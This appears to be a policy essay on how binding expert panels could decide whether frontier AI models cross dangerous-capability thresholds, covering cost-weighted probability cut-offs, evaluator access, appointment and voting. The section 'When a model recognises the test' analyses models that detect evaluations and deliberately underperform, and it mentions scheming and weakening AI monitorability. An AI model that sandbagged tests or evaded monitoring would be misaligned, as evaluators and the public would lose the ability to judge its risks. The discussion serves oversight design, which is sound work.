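A burden of proof is a crude tool because someone still has to choose how strong the proof must be. One way to choose is to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let C1 be the loss from a false alarm, where the panel treats a safe model as over the threshold, and C2 the loss from a miss, where it treats a dangerous model as under it. This simple version assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

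If the panel treats the model as over, it makes a mistake only if the model is really under, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If it treats the model as under, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Treating it as over is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2.

Adding *p* × C1 to both sides gives C1 < *p* × (C1 + C2), and therefore

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and the panel chooses the more likely answer. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The panel should then treat the model as over the capability threshold whenever it puts the chance of that above 10%, even if the model is probably under.

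If the panel considered every success rate equally likely before the test, the model that solved 44 tasks has about a 12% probability of a true success rate above 50%. Treating it as over the threshold has an expected loss of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, and treating it as under has an expected loss of 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, so the panel should treat it as over. If it had solved 43 tasks, the probability would have been about 8%, and the panel should have treated it as under. If wrongly treating a model as under were 99 times as bad as wrongly treating it as over, instead of 9 times, the probability needed to treat it as over would fall from 10% to 1%, and even a score of 39 would be enough.

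Choosing the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. A panel that had seen the model's predecessor fail nearly everything could start from a different assumption and justify a probability lower than 12%. The costs are even harder to set. A developer can estimate the revenue it would lose in a month, but nobody can reliably estimate what a major cyberattack that might not happen would cost. Koessler and colleagues say that setting a limit on risk involves value judgments, including how to treat uncertainty. They also warn that a risk threshold can give people an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and a developer would have the same incentive to underestimate C2.

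For these reasons, the experts shouldn't decide during a dispute how serious each kind of error is. The parties, or a regulator acting for the people a miss would harm, should agree on the cut-off beforehand and write "10%" into the remit. They may disagree strongly about the number, but they won't yet know which model it will affect.

### "Cannot be ruled out"

Companies have often given a third answer, which neither puts a model over the threshold nor clears it. In its first warning about Astra, for example, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's framework has no category for this answer. The closest option open to its Safety Advisory Group is to recommend deeper research before deciding.

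The answer still had serious consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, reports that a significant number of jobs remained paused and that the company had begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The third answer is valuable as a stopgap until there is a firm finding, because precautions can start after a few days of testing and nobody has to overstate the evidence.

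A panel would be tempted to overuse the reply that the threshold cannot be ruled out. If experts clear a model that later helps someone attack a power grid, they will be blamed, but hardly anything that happens later can prove this reply wrong. It is also true of almost any strong model, because there is always another prompt or tool that nobody has tried. Developers would soon treat the reply as routine, and the parties would have paid for a panel without getting a decision.

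The remit can allow an inconclusive answer only as an interim finding. The panel would have to give its current estimate of the probability, identify the test most likely to settle the matter and return with a final answer by a fixed date. If the evidence is still unclear on that date, the agreed probability cut-off determines the answer. Judges who are unsure what happened must also decide the case, and they do so by applying the burden of proof.

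### Should the experts also choose the consequence?

The contract had already fixed the price reduction when the engineer found a turbine two megawatts short, so the engineer only had to determine the shortfall. The same division has several advantages for AI. Cybersecurity experts know whether a model can break into a hardened server, but they have no special authority to decide how much revenue a company should lose. A narrow finding is easier to defend in court. Fixing the consequence beforehand also lets the developer prepare for it.

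There is also a reasonable case for letting the experts decide the consequences as well as the facts. A consequence that seemed sensible when the parties signed may be too harsh or too weak two years later. For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it leaves the company to specify them. A panel that could decide only the facts could start the halt but would have no say in what ended it. Experts who had just spent a month attacking a model would also know better than most people which safeguards might work.

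If the panel were free to choose the consequence, however, it would again be deciding policy, and each side would lobby for the outcome it wanted. A better compromise is to list the possible safeguards in the contract and let the panel decide, as a separate question of fact, whether the developer has put them in place and whether they withstand attack.

The contract can also attach different consequences to different probabilities, since the harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer has to give up. Keeping a model's weights private for a few months does the developer fairly little harm, and publishing them by mistake is irreversible, so the parties might assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 19 to a miss, and forbid publication above 5%. Closing the model to ordinary customers hurts the developer far more, and it can reopen or restrict access later. With losses of 3 and 7, that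 restriction would apply only above 30%. The panel would report a single probability, which is 12% for the model that solved 44 of 100 tasks, so customers could use that model through the developer's interface and the weights would stay private.

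## What evidence and access would the experts need?

The 12% estimate for the model that solved 44 of 100 tasks rests on the assumption that the test brought out everything the model could do. Experts can make that assumption only if they have examined the model thoroughly, and ordinary expert determination gives them little power to insist on such an examination.

By default, an expert may rely on personal knowledge, make her own inquiries and decide from the documents without a hearing. This works well for valuations. A surveyor setting the rent of a shop already knows what similar shops nearby rent for, and she can inspect the premises and call a few letting agents. If the tenant won't show her its accounts, she can probably manage without them. It also works well for building defects, since an engineer who wants to know why a wall has cracked can drill into it.

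The developer of an unreleased AI model holds the model, its training records and the computers that run it, so the expert has nobody else to ask for evidence. Her knowledge of earlier models may mislead her about this one. She also has only the powers that the parties gave her, whereas a court can order a party to disclose documents and punish it for refusing.

Anthropic's Risk Reports show how much can depend on private evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. If the question were whether research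 speed had doubled, and the contract set a 10% cut-off, an expert could easily have answered no from the public report and yes from the private one.

Even private evidence from a developer may not be enough. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report using some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

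### What would the panel have to see and do?

A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. A criminal may get round these safeguards, or steal the model and remove them, so the panel needs a version without them. It also needs permission to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on tasks like those in the test, since anyone who obtained the weights could do the same.

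Elicitation takes time and equipment, including what OpenAI calls a "harness", the setup around a model that affects how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A panel with a poor harness could get a lower score than the developer's staff got from the same model. To prevent this, the contract can guarantee the panel at least the tools and computing power that the developer uses in its tests.

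Training records help the experts interpret a model's score. They can show whether the model saw the test questions in training, and they let the experts compare the model with earlier versions. If an earlier version broke into a system and the current one can't, the experts have reason to investigate. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions, the rewards the model received and how the developer responded to warning signs. It argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

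Records of internal use show what a model has done in real work. They matter most for thresholds about AI research, because no set of test problems can measure whether a company's progress has doubled. Companies have shared such information before. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

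The panel should also interview staff, who can describe problems that the developer's written report might not mention. For example, an engineer who ran the tests could explain that the team gave up after one prompt, or that a promising tool arrived too late to try.

### How sure can the experts be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. Auditors largely take the company's word at the lowest level and should be able to detect deliberate deception at the highest.

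| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with some private information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
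| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already provide the first level and might manage the second by mid-year. They thought the other two might be possible in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

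The level of access a panel needs depends on what it concludes. If a model breaks into five of ten test systems in front of the experts, the first level, a few weeks of access through an interface, is enough to establish that the model has that capability. To conclude that a model lacks the capability, the panel needs at least the second level, because auditors with only the first may miss abilities that take skill to bring out. But the second level takes months, and the example referral lasted 28 days. A standing panel could do much of the slow work before the 28 days began.

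### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role is to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. He cited the precedent of banking, where official supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

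Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September and is paying for the work itself. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

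Anthropic used that power extensively in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore tell roughly how much was missing, but they could not check METR's reasoning. In a binding determination, this secrecy would do less harm as long as the experts, the parties' representatives and any reviewing court could see the evidence.

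Outside evaluation also has some political support. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. They agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls work, so a company could honour the accord without asking anyone whether its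 model had crossed a threshold.

Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), published in the national security journal Just Security, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) had already argued that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges is right about the authority. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that it doesn't just approve what it is shown, but Anthropic can proceed despite the criticism. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation. A law could at least stop a company from removing them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources,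 or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### How the EU can demand information

The European Union can demand information from an unwilling developer, and the AI Act's scientific panel can ask it to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. The rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, first needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 experts). The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

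The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it asks the rapporteur for more details, the two weeks start when it receives them. If the office agrees, the Commission can send the demand to the developer. Only the rapporteur and the contributors working on the task may see the reply, for a limited time, and they must first explain how they will keep it confidential. Even then, the office can refuse them access if it foresees a security risk.

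These safeguards make it hard for a single expert to probe for a company's secrets without good reason. But they would take up half of a 28-day determination before the developer received the question, so the procedure suits a long investigation better than a decision about an imminent release. The experts also need the AI Office's agreement at two points.

When the Commission evaluates a model itself, the experts it appoints can include panel members. Under the AI Act, it can request access to the model through an interface or to the source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Experts working under a private contract have no public authority behind them that can punish a refusal. The Commission would still make the decision, using the evidence its experts gather.

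### When a model recognises the test

Even with full access, experts may underestimate a model's capabilities, because it may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. This may be getting harder to detect. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, based on pre-release tests of models.

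Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model suspected a test and that this suspicion had affected its choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

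A model may recognise a capability test and deliberately fail it, which can invalidate a finding that the model is below the threshold. Suppose the experts start with a 50% estimate that a model can break into hardened systems. Their test detects this ability in nine in ten able models that try, and a model without the ability always fails. If the model fails and the experts assume it tried, their estimate drops from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. With a 10% cut-off, they would treat the model as below the threshold.

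If there were a 30% chance that an able model would recognise the test and hold back, the test would catch only 63% of able models (0.9 × 0.7) and miss 37%. If a model failed the test, the chance that it has the ability would be 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), or 27%, well above the cut-off. The experts would have to reduce the chance of holding back to about 1% before this failed test alone could put the model below the threshold.

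Fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to hide an ability, because the experts are training it to use that ability. The experts can also disguise the test as ordinary work, or check the internal-use records for successes the model failed to repeat. Anthropic's auditors looked for signs of suspicion inside the model, and a panel with access to its internals could do the same. If the experts still have serious doubts, they should raise their probability estimate instead of just mentioning the doubts in their reasons.

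### Can a party answer evidence it may not see?

A developer may have good reasons to hide its training methods from an investor that also backs a rival. Unless the contract provided otherwise, the panel could read the records privately and announce its answer, but a losing investor would then be unable to point out that the panel had misread a log. It would be fairer to let the investor's outside lawyers and technical advisers inspect the records on the developer's premises, on condition that they don't pass the details to their client. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditors, in which only part of the team sees the most sensitive material.

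Security is another reason to keep evidence on the developer's premises. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an unreleased frontier model would be a much more attractive target. However, if the panel works at the developer's office, staff might watch it prepare its tests and adjust the model to suit. The contract should therefore keep the developer's staff out of the panel's files until testing is over.

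A developer can't see the tasks in a classified test like the NSA's, so it might learn that its model had crossed a threshold without being able to argue that half the tasks were faulty. British courts use special advocates in some national security cases. These lawyers have security clearance to see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but normally can't discuss it with that party afterwards. A developer could similarly nominate an engineer with clearance to check the benchmark. It should also receive a summary of the kinds of tasks and the results. If the government can't allow even that, a private panel should base its finding on other tests.

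The panel should publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgments, and that the science of whether people could lose control of AI isn't yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing". Experts know more about measuring hacking skill, but other people still can't improve their methods without seeing them.

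### What should happen if a party refuses access?

Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can't be very strict with it. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered companies a "silent exit" and was fairly reluctant to contest their redactions, explaining that its work relied on good relationships with them. This was reasonable for a voluntary exercise, but a developer facing a binding decision could use a silent exit to avoid an unfavorable result.

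Courts have long had a remedy for missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stones, they should presume the stones were of the finest quality and value them accordingly.

An AI contract can include an adverse presumption of the same kind. The panel sends a written request explaining why it needs the evidence. The party gets a few days to provide it or offer a reasonable substitute, such as running the test itself under the panel's supervision. Any standstill continues in the meantime. If the party still refuses, the panel presumes that the missing evidence would have counted against it.

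If a developer refused to provide a version without safeguards, the experts would normally presume that its model had crossed the threshold. But the drafter shouldn't apply that presumption in every case. Under the 2025 OpenAI–Microsoft contract, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft once a panel verified AGI. So if OpenAI had declared AGI and then refused to let the panel test the system, the sensible presumption would have been that it had not built AGI.

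The presumption should not apply to records that a party never had or that the law forbids it to share. The experts would then rely on the remaining evidence, and any doubt would be resolved against the party with the burden of proof. A party should also be able to end the presumption by providing the evidence later. The panel should state when a finding rests on a presumption, because a government might otherwise read "crossed" and assume that the experts had seen the model demonstrate the capability.

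## Who should sit on the panel, and who should appoint them?

Two experts with the same access and evidence may still disagree about whether a computer system counts as "hardened", so the parties to an AI contract have good reason to care who the experts are.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest way to appoint an expert is to name one in the contract. The parties choose while they are still on good terms, and nobody has to search for an expert when time is short. But within three years that person may have retired, joined a rival laboratory or fallen behind the field, so the contract also needs to name substitutes.

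If the parties wait for a dispute before choosing an expert, they can look for someone with exactly the right skills, but by then they may agree on very little. The law firm Haynes Boone suggests that the contract state the qualifications the expert needs, and perhaps include a shortlist of names. It criticises the contract for London's Olympic stadium, which left even the type of expertise for the parties to agree later. The stadium's owner and its tenant, the football club West Ham United, did agree on a senior barrister. The firm adds that a drafter who can't tell what expertise a question will need should consider whether an expert should decide it at all.

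Each side can instead choose one expert, and those two experts or an outside body can choose a neutral chair. Both sides then have someone on the panel they trust to understand their case. But if each expert supports the side that chose her, the two votes cancel out and the chair decides alone, while the parties pay three people. Such a panel also has nobody to represent third parties, such as hospitals or water companies, that would suffer if the panel wrongly cleared a model.

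An appointing body is harder for either side to control, but it may know less about the subject than the parties do. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) lists information technology among the fields in which it appoints experts. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) mostly draws on surveyors and other construction professionals, who would be poorly suited to testing a frontier model. The best arrangement for AI is probably a list of experts that the parties agree on when they sign, with a body like the ICC choosing someone if nobody on the list can serve.

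### When one side refuses to cooperate

Under the ICC's *Rules for the Appointment of Experts and Neutrals*, one party can apply alone. It pays $5,000 per expert and describes the work and the qualities it wants in the expert. The ICC gives the other party a deadline for comments and then proceeds as it sees fit. Candidates must disclose anything that might call their independence into question. The president of a standing committee makes the final choice, and the appointment binds both parties. A party that ignores the process loses only its chance to comment, and it can still object to the expert for a separate $5,000 fee.

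The ICC will also run the whole procedure, but according to its *Administration of experts proceedings*, the expert's report binds the parties only if all of them have expressly agreed to this in writing.

RICS nominates construction adjudicators in more than 1,000 cases a year and has five days to name each one. It can work this fast because it already has a panel of people it has trained and interviewed. It considers what either party says about who should be appointed, but makes its own decision (RICS, 2023). It leaves the person it appoints to decide first whether the applicant had the right to apply.

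Without an appointing body, the willing party has to go to court. Haynes Boone describes a 2023 case, *Apache v Neo*, in which one company seemed to argue that it did not have to accept an expert on terms it disliked. The High Court observed that this would let the company block the determination, and that a court would probably order it to cooperate. Getting such an order takes time and money, and a developer could release a model while the expert's fee was still in dispute. An AI contract can avoid this by setting out the expert's terms in advance and letting the work start once one party has signed them.

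### The list of 13 names

A party can also cooperate with the appointing body and try to steer its choice. Siemens hired Eurocom to install communications systems at two London Underground stations, and the two companies disputed delays and payment. In 2012, the adjudicator Matthew Molloy found that Eurocom owed Siemens a net sum of about £35,000. The next year, Eurocom's representative, Peter Giles, asked RICS to nominate an adjudicator for a second adjudication.

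The form included a question about whether any adjudicators would have a conflict of interest. Giles replied that RICS should not appoint 13 named people, including Molloy, or anyone connected with a certain law firm. A day later, RICS nominated someone not on the list, and he awarded Eurocom £1.6 million.

Siemens did not see the form until three weeks before that decision. It wrote to the people on the list, and those who replied said they had no conflict. Giles later explained that he used the box mainly as "a pre-emptive rejection list".

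Ramsey (2014), in *Eurocom Ltd v Siemens Plc*, refused to enforce the award. The judge had not heard Giles cross-examined, so he did not make a final decision on fraud. But he found a very strong initial case that Giles had answered the question falsely, either deliberately or recklessly. On that basis, Eurocom's application was invalid and the adjudicator had no power to decide anything. It did not matter whether the answer had deceived RICS, and Siemens did not have to show anything wrong with the adjudicator it got.

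Giles argued that his list saved everyone time, because a party that disliked the nominated adjudicator could let its notice lapse and apply again. An AI contract should remove that option too, by sending a withdrawn question back to the same experts if the party raises it again.

Courts have applied the ruling sparingly. CMS's *Misrepresentations on nomination form invalidate adjudication* reports that in 2025 the ruling defeated enforcement for only the second time. In that case, the company RNJM had told RICS that an adjudicator had a conflict because of a "dispute over payment". He had ruled against RNJM twice, and RNJM had not paid his fees. In a 2024 case, the court did not invalidate a nomination where the form mentioned only a "potential" conflict and called certain appointments inappropriate.

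The RICS's *Non Rent Review Application Form* (2024) now asks for a reason beside each name and cites the Eurocom case as a warning. Another nominating body, TeCSA, ignores requests to exclude people unless there is a genuine legal conflict, according to vLex's *Nominating An Adjudicator Getting It Right*.

The form for requesting AI experts should have separate boxes for conflicts of interest and preferences, and the other party should receive a copy the same day. RICS normally sends a copy as a courtesy, but the judge held that fairness did not require this. RICS could still find an adjudicator overnight with 13 candidates excluded. But if only 20 people could properly test whether a model can break out of a browser, a party that excluded 13 of them would come close to choosing the panel itself.

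### Choosing before there is a dispute

Giles knew whom to exclude because he knew the subject of the dispute and who had already ruled against his client. Parties who choose a standing panel when they sign the contract don't yet know which model it will examine or which test will be controversial, so they can't pick experts for their views on that test.

Choosing the experts before a dispute arises protects an AI contract less well than a building contract. When a builder and an owner sign, neither can be sure who will later claim money from whom. But a developer can usually predict that it will want its models to fall below a safety threshold, so it has a reason to prefer lenient experts from the start. An appointing body should therefore choose at least the chair. Members should also serve fixed terms, and the developer should not control reappointment, so that it can't drop a strict member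 after an unwelcome finding.

If the standing panel is large and someone picks a few members for each case, that person can still steer the outcome by choosing who decides it. Drawing lots among the members with the right skills would largely prevent this.

### How the European Commission chose 60 people

The AI Act's scientific panel, a large standing body that advises the Commission but cannot bind it, took about a year to appoint. The Commission invited applications in June 2025, closed the call in September and appointed the members on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) and its underlying regulation set the rules in the table. The participating countries are the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to both the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European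 Economic Area (EEA).

| Feature | Rule | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A PhD or equivalent experience, and proven knowledge of at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation or cyber offence | Competence |
| Public call | Individuals apply, and the Commission selects | Both: it widens the pool and makes the selection more open |
| Nationality | One to three members from each participating country, and at least four-fifths of the panel from these countries together | Legitimacy |
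| Gender | Preference for the under-represented gender between equally qualified candidates | Legitimacy |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Competence, because knowledge of AI dates quickly |
| Reserve list | Suitable candidates without a seat can replace members who leave | Competence |
| Chair | The Commission appoints a member whom the panel recommends | Legitimacy |

The panel must have at least one member from each participating country, unless a country has no suitable applicant or the panel would lack necessary expertise. Liechtenstein has no member. Of the 60 people the European Commission lists, 49 come from participating countries, one more than the required 48. This quota may have kept out some strong candidates from elsewhere, although the list alone isn't enough to confirm that.

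After consulting the chair, the European Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for a particular task, so three people can do most of the work, as on a construction panel. This lets the Commission influence who examines a question, though the panel's right to send alerts without being asked limits that influence.

Broad representation doesn't guarantee acceptance. The United Nations chose its 40-member scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants, according to its *FAQ*. The United Nations reported that the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. An American representative objected to "the nontransparent way" they were chosen, according to the Inquirer. That panel only writes reports, and the United States, where most leading developers are based, would presumably object more strongly to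 one that could stop a release.

A panel that settles a payment between a developer and an investor needs little legitimacy with outsiders, because both parties have agreed to it. Nationality quotas would also shrink an already small pool of experts. If a regulator or the public will rely on the finding, it matters more that outsiders can see how the experts were appointed.

### Are five experts better than three?

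The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the mathematics of this question to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his theorem in 1785. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A panel of three reaches the right answer by majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

A panel of three experts is therefore right 89.6% of the time, a panel of five 94.2% and a panel of seven 96.7%, so each extra pair adds less accuracy than the one before.

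Independence is the hard assumption to meet. Experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same methods. If each expert is right 80% of the time and all their errors are shared, a panel of any size is also right 80% of the time.

Real panels fall in between. If one model in ten hides its ability from every standard test and fools all the experts, each expert must be right about 89% of the time on the other nine to be right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three such experts would be right 86.9% of the time and a vote of five 89%, but no number of them could exceed 90%. Adding one expert with an unusual test that exposes the tenth model would help more than adding a dozen who use the standard tests.

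AI evaluation is a small field, and shared errors are a danger. Five of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong or used to belong to one research centre in Cambridge, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Ten are affiliated with ELLIS, a European research network (ELLIS, 2026). Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN one. These ties are not improper, and these people may well be the best available, but experts who trained together and use the same software are likely to miss some of the same things.

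The UN allows no more than two members of its 40-person AI panel to share a nationality or institutional affiliation. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warns that this could exclude world-class talent. That is a serious drawback for a panel of that size, but a panel of three could much more easily limit itself to one member per institution. The experts should also run some of their tests separately, with different tools, before they compare results.

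### Which skills need a vote?

A panel on cyberattacks needs someone who knows how to evaluate models and someone who breaks into well-defended systems professionally. It also needs a statistician's skills to judge what 44 successes in 100 tasks can prove. For a biological threshold, a virologist should replace the hacker. According to the European Commission's *Expertise eligibility and application*, the EU's experts on medical devices sit on 11 specialist panels, including separate ones for orthopaedics and the circulatory system. AI could similarly have a separate panel for each hazard, and the same evaluators and statisticians could serve on several.

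The panel will also need legal advice when the parties dispute the wording, but a lawyer's vote on a technical fact can do harm. Suppose a panel has two experts who are each independently right 80% of the time and a lawyer who can only guess. Both experts are right 64% of the time. They disagree 32% of the time, and the lawyer picks the right side in half of those cases, which adds 16 percentage points. The panel is therefore right 80% of the time, no better than either expert alone. A lawyer who followed the evidence closely would do better than guess, but she could help just as much by advising the panel without voting.

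A single expert is cheaper and faster and can't deadlock, which suits a narrow question such as how much computing a developer used in training. But few people have every skill needed to assess a cyber threshold. Under the ICC's appointment rules, if no candidate has all the qualities the parties agreed on, the ICC may ask whether they want several experts who together do. The rules also allow a company to serve as the expert. An evaluation organisation would bring its own staff, equipment and security, but the contract should name the people who will do the work. Otherwise, the parties may choose an organisation for its famous researchers and have the work done by its newest recruits.

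### Majority votes and dissents

A majority vote treats the two possible mistakes alike, while other voting rules make one less likely and the other more likely. The table shows how often each rule fails when three independent experts are each right 80% of the time.

| Votes needed to find a model over the threshold | Misses a model that is over | Wrongly restricts a model that is under |
|---|---|---|
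| One of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Requiring unanimity to restrict a model would be reckless where missing a model over the threshold is much worse than restricting one under it. It would also let an expert chosen by the developer block the restriction. Letting any one expert restrict a model would catch nearly all models over the threshold, but it would also restrict almost half of those under it.

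Counting votes also fits poorly with a probability cut-off such as 10%. Suppose three experts, each right 80% of the time, start from even odds and vote two to one that a model is under the threshold. That split has a probability of 9.6% if the model is over and 38.4% if it is under, so the chance that the model is over is 9.6 / (9.6 + 38.4), or 20%. This exceeds the cut-off, so the panel should treat the model as over, even though most of its members think it is under. A unanimous vote for "under" would reduce the chance to about 1.5% if the experts' errors were independent, but the chance would still be 20% if they shared all their errors.

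Each expert should write down a probability before hearing the others, then discuss the evidence and revise it. The panel can use the median, which one extreme opinion can't move far. The EU panel's rules must provide for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal typically passes unless someone objects by a deadline. That works well for routine business, but on a capability finding, silence may only mean that an expert hasn't read the test logs. Every member should therefore have to give a figure.

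Published dissents would show how close the decision was and help the next panel, which might find that the dissenter had spotted a real flaw in a test. They would also give the losing party material for a court challenge, so the contract should state that the middle figure settles the matter despite any dissent. To protect members who depend on developers for access, the panel could publish dissents anonymously, but if each side had chosen one of the three members, readers could easily guess who wrote them. This is another reason to have a neutral body choose all three.

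## Which conflicts of interest should disqualify an expert?

A neutral body that chooses the whole panel still needs to know which candidates to reject, and English law offers little guidance. A court can remove an arbitrator for apparent bias, meaning circumstances in which a fair and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, whether or not the arbitrator was actually biased. But courts have generally set aside a contractual expert's decision only if someone proved actual bias.

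### Why courts are easier on experts

The main authority is *Macro v Thompson (No 3)*, a 1990s case about an auditor's valuation of company shares. Mr Justice Robert Walker pointed out that auditors, architects and actuaries often have a long professional relationship with one side. If the appearance of partiality alone could undo their decisions, they would struggle to do the work that contracts give them. Mr Justice Cooke kept the distinction between arbitrators and experts in *Bernhard Schulte v Nile Holdings* (2004), a dispute over an accounting determination. An arbitrator acts much like a judge, but an expert need not follow a judge's rules of fairness unless the contract requires it.

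This makes sense for a small company. The auditor already knows the accounts, so the valuation is quick and cheap, and the shareholders knew who would do it when they signed. If the auditor favours the director who hires him, the shareholders who lose money had accepted that risk.

A biased AI panel might harm hospitals and water companies that never accepted that risk and would find actual bias almost impossible to prove. Bias rarely leaves written evidence, and much of the panel's reasoning may be secret, as most of METR's best evidence about Anthropic was. People who can't check the reasoning have to judge the experts by their circumstances.

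Courts are stricter about conflicts of interest when a decision rests on more than a private agreement. The law requires construction adjudicators to be impartial, and courts can refuse to enforce their decisions for apparent bias. In *Glencot v Ben Barrett* (2001), a judge declined to enforce a decision because the adjudicator had also acted as mediator in the parties' settlement talks. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal of a licence for Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because an expert consulted on it had ties to a rival product. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties cited a pharmaceuticals ruling in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* when it warned that AI developers would get decisions overturned in the same way if the EU's panel was not objectively impartial.

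A contract whose panel protects the public should therefore expressly adopt the apparent bias test, which the parties are free to do. But a losing developer could then search ten years of an expert's conference trips for something that looks bad. To limit this, candidates can disclose their ties before appointment, the parties can have three days to object, and the appointing body can rule immediately. After that, a party could object only to a tie that the expert had hidden or acquired since.

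### What arbitration can lend

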